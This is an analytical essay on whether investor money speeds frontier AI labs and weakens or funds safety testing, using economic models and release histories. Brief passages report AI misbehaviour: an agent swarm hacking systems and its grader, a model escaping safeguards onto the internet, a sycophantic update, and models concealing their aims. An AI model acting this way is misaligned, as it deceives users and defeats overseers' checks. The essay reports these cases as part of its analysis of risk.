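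*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing might speed up AI development, using a model of three labs from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow a common rule on how much compute they put into making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Removing the reward for beating the others would close more than 90% of that gap, even if each lab still ignored the danger it caused the rest. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

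In Gan's model, money for safety offsets little of the risk from this haste. If every lab raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

These figures illustrate the argument more than they test it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the labs' desire to win at the level that would make them race that fast. The calculation therefore shows how strong that desire would have to be, but not that real labs have it. The model does not include investors. They matter only if they make winning more valuable to a lab.

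### Work that investors can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding one part of a job can harm the rest of it. If schools pay teachers according to test results, teachers will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity, which is hard to score.

Suppose an employee divides their time between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour. If only the first task earns a bonus for extra hours, they will spend all their time on it, including hours they would have spent on the second without extra pay. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer cannot measure an important task, a flat salary may work better than a bonus.

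Investors can easily see a lab's revenue, its models' test scores and its release dates, but not a disaster that an extra month of testing prevented. Anthropic has warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline, which suggests that this problem will get worse as models improve. The problem could also push labs towards safety projects that produce a clear figure, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, and away from harder questions, such as whether the model conceals its aims.

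A stock market listing also lets employees who own shares see exactly how much they lose when the company's value falls, but they have no comparable figure to show when a disaster has become more likely. Anthropic's market value, for example, had slipped from its first-day level towards $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan.

People who care about safety will do some safety work even if they are paid to do something else. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which should have weakened the effect. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

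### Who pays for a disaster

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the money they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed in 1976 how this encourages risk-shifting, in which owners take bigger gambles because they keep the gains while others bear much of the loss.

Suppose a company owes its lenders 100. A safe project will bring in 110, leaving 10 for the shareholders. A risky project has an even chance of bringing in 200 or nothing, so it is worth only 100 on average. The shareholders still prefer the risky project because they keep 100 if it succeeds and lose nothing further if it fails, which makes it worth 50 to them on average. The safe project would have repaid the lenders in full, but the risky one gives them an even chance of getting nothing.

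This is a smaller concern for Anthropic than for a company close to bankruptcy, because Anthropic has a large cash reserve. But its compute commitments are much larger than that reserve, so its position could change quickly if revenue fell.

The public is more exposed than the lenders, since it did not agree to take the risk and earns no interest for it. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a company has too little reason to be careful when it could cause more harm than it can pay for. If it owns $1 billion and risks causing $10 billion of damage, it can lose only the $1 billion, however strict the courts are. It also has little reason to insure against the other $9 billion.

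Suppose that a disaster in the release example would also do 10,000 of harm to outsiders. Releasing now adds 400 of expected harm to them, while testing first adds 100. With a prize of 1,000, releasing now is worth 120 after subtracting that harm, and testing first is worth 309. The lab still compares its own payoffs, 520 and 409, and releases now. If it had to pay for all the harm and could afford to, it would test first. Testing is better overall whenever a disaster would do more than about 3,700 of harm to outsiders, and that figure leaves out the rival's losses, which offset much of what the lab gains by hurrying.

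Limited liability explains less about a catastrophe that kills everyone, because shareholders and executives would die too. They would still bear only a tiny part of the total harm, but they care a great deal about that part.

### What has to be true

The argument depends heavily on how much testing lowers a lab's chance of finishing first. In the example, three months of testing lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. If the drop were less than about 2.5 points, the lab would test even for a prize of 1,000. Race models often include this disadvantage as an assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, safe development is both slower and more expensive. A lab that can test one model while it trains the next may lose little time, and customers may prefer a supplier with a better safety record.

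The danger to the lab itself also has to be fairly small for releasing now to be the better choice. If releasing now carried a 19% chance of disaster instead of 4%, the lab would do about as well by testing first, even with the large prize. A valuable company also has more to lose, and people who think investment pays for safety rely on this.

This argument requires only that investors and labs believe the lead will last. Anthropic's loss of ground in the third quarter of 2026 is a reason to doubt that it will, but a false belief would have the same effect on a lab's decision as a true one.

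The least certain assumption is that investors determine how much a lab wants to win. Coxon describes people who want to be first because they distrust everyone else. If a lab's leaders already think that first place is worth 1,000, convincing their investors that it is worth only 150 will not change the leaders' minds, though it might slow them down by leaving them less money for compute.

### What the view predicts

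If this view is right, labs should test for less time when a rival has just launched a model or when they are about to raise money. The effect should be stronger at labs that depend on outside investors than at Google DeepMind, which needs them less.

Two events from the autumn of 2026 do not fit well with the theory that this money weakens safety. Huo (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* that OpenAI decided to delay its stock market listing. Constantin reports that OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A lab that always put speed and fundraising first would have done neither. The joint call for a slowdown from Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei fits the theory better, because labs in a prisoner's dilemma would all like the others to slow down with them.

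If this view is right, safety's share of a lab's budget should also shrink as the lab raises more money, even if safety spending rises in dollars. The best-known evidence for this view is OpenAI's failure to give Leike's team the compute it had promised. A lab that doubled its spending and kept safety's share constant would be evidence against it.

If this money weakens safety, we would expect investors to press labs to remove governance rules that limit returns or let someone else stop a release. *The OpenAI Files* warned of this pressure. We would also expect labs to weaken their published safety pledges when keeping them would delay an important model. It would be evidence against this view if a board or trustees blocked a profitable release over shareholders' objections and kept their power afterwards.

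## The case that this money pays for safety

Supporters of well-funded labs argue that researchers need to study powerful AI, that only rich companies can afford to build it, and that a leading company can show others how to build it carefully. If they are right, investors' belief in self-improving AI is useful even when the investors care only about returns, because it gives careful developers money they could not easily get elsewhere.

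### Studying the most capable models

OpenAI made part of this argument in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI to address AI's effects on society because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, so researchers can study some dangers and test some safety methods only on large models. It concluded that safety research needs an organisation that can work with such models and also puts safety first.

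Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares research on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, but current ones can, and Amodei calls them an almost endless "gold mine of insight". In one 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. Researchers could not have learned much about such behaviour from a model too weak to attempt it.

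Building these models costs billions of dollars, far more than a university or charity has.

But researchers can study a model without owning it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Some useful experiments are also cheap. Anthropic's agents spent about $18,000 on one alignment project. Money for bigger models can even hinder the research, because investors who pay for faster progress shorten the time left for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability. Amodei wants to extend that time by a year or two.

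### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety should work. Other labs can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so competitors have to match those practices. Detailed public reports on AI's risks help society oversee the industry.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

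Money matters here because the leading company has the most influence over the others. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The recruitment story is plausible, since labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, but it comes from the head of a company that benefits from it. It also applies only to practices that job candidates can see.

The spread of safety frameworks looks like a race to the top. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay, notes that the three have a similar structure but suggests that the labs may simply have faced similar pressure from regulators. Governments were asking for such documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them.

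Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might follow its own protocols only if other labs adopted similar ones. A leader that acts first could reassure labs that are waiting for each other. But a leader that weakens its rules gives the others a reason to weaken theirs.

Outside evaluators are a more recent example. After Anthropic committed to them on its own, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Labs also copy each other's statements quickly. Leaders of other large AI companies reportedly backed Amodei's September call for slower development within days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

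Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It announced the delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

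If the new model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay costs about $780 million, less than 1% of what the listing raised. A lab that was running out of cash would have found that loss much harder to accept. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had no new stock market money at the time. Anthropic's timing also fits the opposite view, since a company under pressure from investors might wait until it has their money before announcing a delay.

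### A company with more to lose

Charter value is the future profit a firm would lose if a disaster closed it, which gives the firm a reason to be cautious. The term comes from banking, where a charter is a licence to operate. The US government insured bank deposits for a fixed fee, so risky banks paid no more than safe ones and depositors had little reason to worry. Bank owners could take risks with insured money, but this caused few major problems for almost fifty years.

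In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tried to explain why serious trouble in banking began only in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that limited competition had once made bank charters too valuable to risk, and that as competition grew and charters lost value, banks bought riskier assets and kept less capital to absorb losses. The 1988 working paper tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* explains that Keeley estimated charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with less charter value took more risk, but later studies of the link had mixed results.

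Anthropic appears to have a great deal of charter value, since most of its price rests on profits that it has yet to earn.

In the earlier release-or-test example, a disaster cost the lab 200 on top of whatever it would have earned from the race. Suppose the lab also has a valuable business that it keeps whether it finishes first or second but loses in a disaster. That raises the cost of a disaster to 5,000. First place is still worth 1,000:

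Release now: 0.96 × (0.50 × 1,000 + 0.50 × 100) − 0.04 × 5,000 = 328

Test first: 0.99 × (0.35 × 1,000 + 0.65 × 100) − 0.01 × 5,000 = 361

The lab now does better by testing whether or not its rival tests, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. If the rival tests, the lab gets 495 by testing and 458 by not testing. The lab switches to testing once a disaster would cost it about 3,900. People outside the company also benefit, even though the lab doesn't take them into account.

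A high valuation has this effect only if most of it does not depend on finishing first. In the new example, the lab is worth about 18% more if it finishes first than if it finishes second. With the same odds, it would stop testing if that gap were more than about 22%.

Charter value encourages caution most when investors believe least in the self-improvement narrative. Investors who expect Anthropic's revenue to grow by 25% a year and see an 8% chance of a huge success think the company is worth about $9.9 trillion today if it wins and $770 billion if it does not, a ratio of 13 to 1. A lab with those beliefs would test before release only if testing lowered its chance of winning by less than 2 percentage points. Investors who expect 43% growth and ignore self-improvement think Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion whether or not it wins, so they would want it to test.

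### Late, untraceable and shared disasters

Even with 5,000 to lose, the lab tests only if it counts at least 80% of a disaster's cost. Investors who want a 15% yearly return count a loss a year and a half away at about 81% of its size. If the harm would come much later, the lab releases now instead of testing first. Executives who expect to sell their shares before the harm occurs have even less reason to wait.

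The lab also releases now if it thinks there is less than an 80% chance that anyone will trace the disaster to its model. For example, criminals might use several companies' models to plan an attack, and investigators might never learn which one gave the crucial help.

Some disasters would ruin careful and careless labs alike, perhaps because governments would respond by banning frontier AI. In the example, this does not change the lab's choice, since its own testing does not affect its rival's accidents. In practice, this shared risk could make the race worse, because a lab that considers itself the most careful may decide that it must stay ahead to protect its own business, much as Coxon's former colleagues thought nobody else would act responsibly. If a disaster would kill everyone, owning a valuable company gives people no further reason to prevent it.

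### What customers can see

A good reputation can also be too valuable to risk. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will keep its promises about quality if no court can enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers discover poor quality after buying, tell everyone else and never come back.

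Suppose a good product costs $10 to make, a poor one costs $7, and customers cannot tell them apart in the shop. If competition pushes the price down to $10, an honest firm makes no profit and has nothing to lose, so it will sell the poor product and save $3. If the price is $11, cheating still saves $3, but the firm gives up a profit of $1 a year on each regular customer. At 10% interest those future profits are worth $10 today, so the firm earns more by staying honest. The premium over cost has to be at least 30 cents to prevent cheating. Klein and Leffler concluded that keeping firms honest takes both good information and higher profits than a fully competitive market would allow.

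This supports the idea that business customers will pay for AI safety, at least in the form of reliability and security. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will notice if the agent deletes files or leaks clients' details. The bank can test the agent before buying it and switch suppliers afterwards. A lab with a profitable business and a good reputation therefore has a strong reason to prevent such failures.

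Protection against catastrophe is different, because a bank could use a model for years without learning whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A safeguard against this would also mostly benefit people other than the bank, so even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay extra for it. If a disaster happened and nobody knew whose model was responsible, customers might lose trust in every lab. Klein and Leffler point out that firms let quality fall when the whole industry shares the loss in this way.

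The two kinds of safety overlap. Training a model to follow instructions and report honestly makes it a better product and may also make it easier to control. Revenue from customers can pay for that work, but it gives a lab no reason to go further once customers stop noticing the difference. Customers would be satisfied with a model that does its work well while concealing its aims.

A lab can also lose customers over its principles. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for its principles, but it does little to show that the company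 will earn that revenue back as a result.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) describes a similar warning from Anthropic, which told investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. A list of risks naturally leaves out the benefits of caution, but Mowshowitz thought the filing as a whole played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would make sense if Anthropic expected investors to dislike them.

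### What insurers may not cover

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover an AI catastrophe. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Insurance usually rewards caution because insurers inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. If insurers do not know how to judge AI risks, a lab cannot lower its premium by running better tests, and the market loses an outside inspector with its own money at stake.

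A lack of insurance strengthens the charter value argument for the lab itself, because shareholders bear losses that an insurer would otherwise have paid. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

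Shareholders still cannot lose more than the company is worth, so the rest of a very large loss would fall on other people. Keeley's banks took risks at the expense of an insurer that charged them too little, and a lab would pay the public nothing for bearing its risks. A higher valuation helps with smaller disasters, because the company has more to lose and may be able to raise more money to compensate victims. But the copyright settlement was only 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its listing, so losses of that size give shareholders little reason to accept a long delay. Charter value should restrain a lab most when a disaster could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, would come soon after release and would clearly be its fault.

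## The case that investors follow the technology and do not drive it

Investment can weaken safety or pay for it only if investors change what labs do, and some people doubt that they do. One group thinks that founders' beliefs, technical progress and rivalry between countries determine how fast AI develops, and that investors put money in once there is something worth buying. Another group thinks that talk of self-improving AI is mostly salesmanship. They agree that it raises money but think its main harm is distracting people from problems that AI already causes.

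### Founders, governments and labs with other backers

The idea of self-improving machines came long before investors' money, and even before I. J. Good wrote about it in 1965. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's name to a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which listed "self-improvement" by machines as a research topic. The organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. But Bender, a linguist and a critic of the industry, adds that they chose the name partly to appeal to funders.

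The founders of today's labs also stated their beliefs before they could raise large sums. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI started, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Richard Seymour, a harsh critic of the labs, accepts in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such fears helped motivate OpenAI's founding. OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations, so its founders had no shareholders to please.

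But although the founders' beliefs determined OpenAI's goal, the size of the models it could build depended on investors' money. OpenAI received about $130 million in donations, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for compute.

Rivalry between governments also predates the largest funding rounds. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Labs tell investors something very similar, so governments may be repeating the labs' claims as well as pressuring the labs. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What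 To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, complain that policymakers are falling for "the narrative of Big Tech".

A more direct comparison is between labs with unusual backers and their rivals. If they move at similar speeds, investors may not matter much. Google DeepMind has released models about as quickly as its rivals, although its parent's profits pay for most of its work. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, whose founder said in 2024 that the lab's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on reasoning tests as a model OpenAI had released the month before.

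This comparison is limited because a lab can hurry in response to other labs' investors. Google had built a chatbot before ChatGPT launched but had not released it to the public. It announced one within ten weeks of the launch. OpenAI could afford to offer ChatGPT free to millions of people partly because Microsoft had invested in it. DeepSeek built on a kind of reasoning model that OpenAI had already shown to work. Neither case shows how fast Google or DeepSeek would have moved if nobody had financed their rivals.

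### Salesmanship and present harms

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a product could kill everyone has accepted the seller's claim that it is extraordinarily powerful. In Jacobin, Seymour applies the term to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Seymour thinks both men are sincere but argues that their warnings make the labs' work seem supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment.

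In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

School technology is a smaller example. In NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn recalls that academics rushed to condemn AI that detects pupils' emotions, although hardly any schools used it. They paid less attention to the bad everyday software that students and teachers struggled with. Selwyn thinks many education companies mainly want to develop an idea that attracts more investment, and that critics who dwell on the idea help them attract it.

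In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that tested whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. Participants who read about existential risks from AI were no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But a regulator with a small staff may have to choose which risks to address, even if ordinary people can worry about several at once.

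In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in May 2026 that governments neglect measures that would help against both today's criminals and future AI. They want more money for finding security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had praised their work on the economy but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They blame the neglect on slow, fragmented policymaking and the political appeal of placing the burden on AI companies. If they are right, much of this work would remain undone even if labs stopped predicting superintelligence.

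### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it gradually and think people can keep control of it. After a lab trains a better model, companies still have to turn it into products, customers have to reorganise their work, and regulators have to respond. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) extends the argument to AI that improves itself. They argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

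Slow adoption would make being first less valuable to investors. If profits arrive only as fast as organisations change, rivals have years to catch up, and a buyer of Anthropic's shares should ignore the chance of a huge success from self-improvement. At the offer price, the buyer is then betting only on 43% yearly growth. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in 2025 is consistent with slow adoption. Even its current revenue of about $68 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the world economy, so one supplier can grow very quickly while most organisations change slowly.

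Progress in 2026 has led Narayanan to qualify the argument. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude now leads, Narayanan argued that handing a task to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that automating a process need not speed up progress. Software companies whose AI writes nearly all their code still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. Similarly, individual scientists have become more productive, but overall scientific progress has slowed by most measures. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over.

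In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk from November, Vinsel (2026) said that hype persuades people to experiment with new tools but that they keep using a tool only if it proves useful. Investors cannot try out a self-improving AI before they pay for a share of its future profits.

Newport (2026), another sceptic, goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying the labs cannot build superintelligence and calling recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch". That description is hard to reconcile with AI's fast-growing share of research work at Anthropic, though this growth does not prove that a full self-improvement loop is coming. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that AI pioneers and people with strong forecasting records take the idea seriously. The AI Futures Project, which expects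 self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the resulting models would overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Narayanan also thinks that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could lead to humans losing control of AI, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a lab uses. He disagrees with the labs mainly about how close that loop is and what would follow from it.

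### Cause and effect in both directions

Good models attract investment, which pays for better ones. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the computers that trained GPT-3, released in 2020. That research led to ChatGPT, whose success helped OpenAI raise billions more from Microsoft in January 2023. An account that starts in 2022 therefore shows investors following the technology, but it leaves out the 2019 investment that helped pay for it. Public excitement adds to this cycle. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that investment in AI both requires hype and causes it to compound.

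A small model shows why a correlation cannot settle the matter. Let C be how fast a lab develops and releases models, and M the money it raises:

C = aM + u

M = bC + v

Here a is the effect of money on speed, and b is the effect of speed on money. The term u stands for everything else that makes a lab fast, such as a scientific discovery or an ambitious founder, and v for everything else that brings in money, such as low interest rates or investor fashion. Suppose u and v are unrelated and vary by the same amount.

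If investors only follow, one extra unit of speed might attract one extra unit of money. If they only drive, one extra unit of money might add half a unit of speed. In both cases, a researcher who compared many labs would find that one extra unit of money goes with half a unit of extra speed, so the comparison would not show whether money causes speed or speed attracts money.

A change in v would distinguish the two cases. If investors became keener for reasons unrelated to AI, speed would stay the same in the first case but rise by half as much as the money in the second.

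### A partly true belief can still drive investment

Investors can respond to real progress and still push labs further than that progress would justify. The economist Robert Shiller, who set out his "narrative economics" in a 2017 lecture and a 2019 book, argues that popular stories change how people spend and invest, whether or not the stories are true. He borrows his mathematics from the study of epidemics. If S is the share of people who have not yet caught a story and I is the share who are spreading it, then:

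Change in I = cSI − fI

The story spreads at rate c, and people lose interest at rate f. If c is 0.6 a month and f is 0.3, the number of people spreading the story grows until half of the population has picked it up, and then shrinks. Enthusiasm for self-improving AI could therefore rise or fall, changing v, without any news about the technology.

Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza studied how companies respond to such enthusiasm in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009). According to their theory of catering, managers invest in whatever shareholders overvalue because doing so raises the share price for a while. Suppose the market overvalues a company's investments by a fraction α, and γ is the chance that a typical shareholder will sell before the market corrects its mistake. The company keeps investing until its last dollar creates true value of:

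1 / (1 + αγ)

α measures only how much investors overvalue a company's investments, so the investments may still be mostly sound. If α is 0, the company invests until its last dollar creates a dollar of value. If α is 20% and half of the investors will sell before the price corrects, the company keeps investing until its last dollar creates only 91 cents of value.

Polk and Sapienza found that listed US companies whose accounts suggested that their shares were overpriced invested more than similar companies. The effect was stronger for companies that spent heavily on research and whose shares were traded often, and companies that invested heavily later earned poor returns for their shareholders. The accounting measure may partly reflect good opportunities rather than overpricing, and the study covered spending on buildings and equipment, not safety tests. The theory still weakens the comparison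 with Google, because a company can cater to its shareholders without raising money from them, and Google's parent has been on the stock market since 2004.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

| Comparison | If investors drive labs | If investors follow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs with and without outside investors | Labs that need investors test for less time | Testing times are similar | Labs react to one another |
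| One lab before and after a funding round | Launches come early, just before the round | Launch dates do not depend on rounds | A lab may raise money because a good model is ready |
| A funding shock unrelated to AI | Launches and testing change | Little changes | A shock to funding also changes how much compute a lab can buy |
| A technical advance with no new money | Labs wait for investors to respond | Labs speed up at once | Investors may respond within days |
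| Internal records of launch decisions | Executives discuss the next round or the share price | Executives discuss rivals, readiness or their mission | Labs rarely publish such records |

Funding shocks are the most promising of these, but they rarely happen without other changes at the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, so the lab lost a likely source of further money for reasons unrelated to AI. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was already a successful competitor when Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. An outsider cannot separate the effects of losing FTX from the effects of ChatGPT's success.

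Interest rates change often and affect every lab at once. If a rise in rates leads investors to want a yearly return of 16% instead of 15%, a payoff ten years away loses about 8% of its present value, while next year's profit loses less than 1%. The rise should therefore slow labs that depend on distant profits more than it slows Google if investors drive labs, but leave the gap between those labs and Google about the same if investors only follow the technology.

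## Whether investor pressure has shortened testing before release

We can check whether investors make labs hurry by comparing Google with labs that need outside money, and by comparing how each lab behaves during and between funding rounds. Launch dates are public, but labs rarely reveal how long they tested a finished model, so much of the evidence on testing comes from staff, outside testers and journalists.

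### How quickly models follow each other

The table lists the main releases since 2023, leaving out cheaper versions and models made only for programming. The last row is a selection.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June, updated October) | Gemini 1.5 (February), Gemini 2.0 (December) |
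| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), four models in the seven weeks to 18 November |

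OpenAI released models about six months apart between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and about three months apart from then until GPT-5.2. Anthropic started at a faster pace and sped up less. Google's fastest stretch was its most recent. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

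Shorter gaps between releases do not necessarily mean less testing, because labs may be building models faster. METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. Ortutay reports that it estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers thought AI's own help explained much of the change. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits recursive self-improvement for the lab's quicker releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

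Suppose a lab used to spend 24 weeks building a model and four weeks testing it. If it learns to build twice as fast, it can release a model every 16 weeks instead of every 28 without shortening testing. But testing now takes up a quarter of the cycle instead of a seventh, so it looks like a bigger obstacle to anyone who wants to release sooner.

### How long labs have tested

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research for most of a year instead of releasing it. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. The delay suggests restraint, which Anthropic gave up once other companies had moved ahead.

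OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. It gave its staff much less time with GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed the safety team's tests into one week and had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later put the time at nine days and reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before that conference opened. The company denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

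In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some had less than a week to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and one also blamed growing demand for the models. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

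The fall from six months to a few days probably overstates how much testing time has shrunk. The six months included work on GPT-4's behaviour as well as tests, and some of the later testing took place on unfinished versions of a model. Still, automation does little to uncover dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of these.

Customers can also push a lab to release too early. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because people in a trial had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

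In its best-known lapse, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published the model card, a summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, only about three weeks later. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish such reports with major releases, and it defended the delay by calling the first version experimental. The late card does not prove that the tests were late, but it meant people were using the model before outsiders could check the tests.

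### When a rival releases first

OpenAI revised its safety framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. Under the revision, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own protections stronger than the other lab's.

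Anthropic had made a similar change earlier. Its 2023 framework allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the risk.

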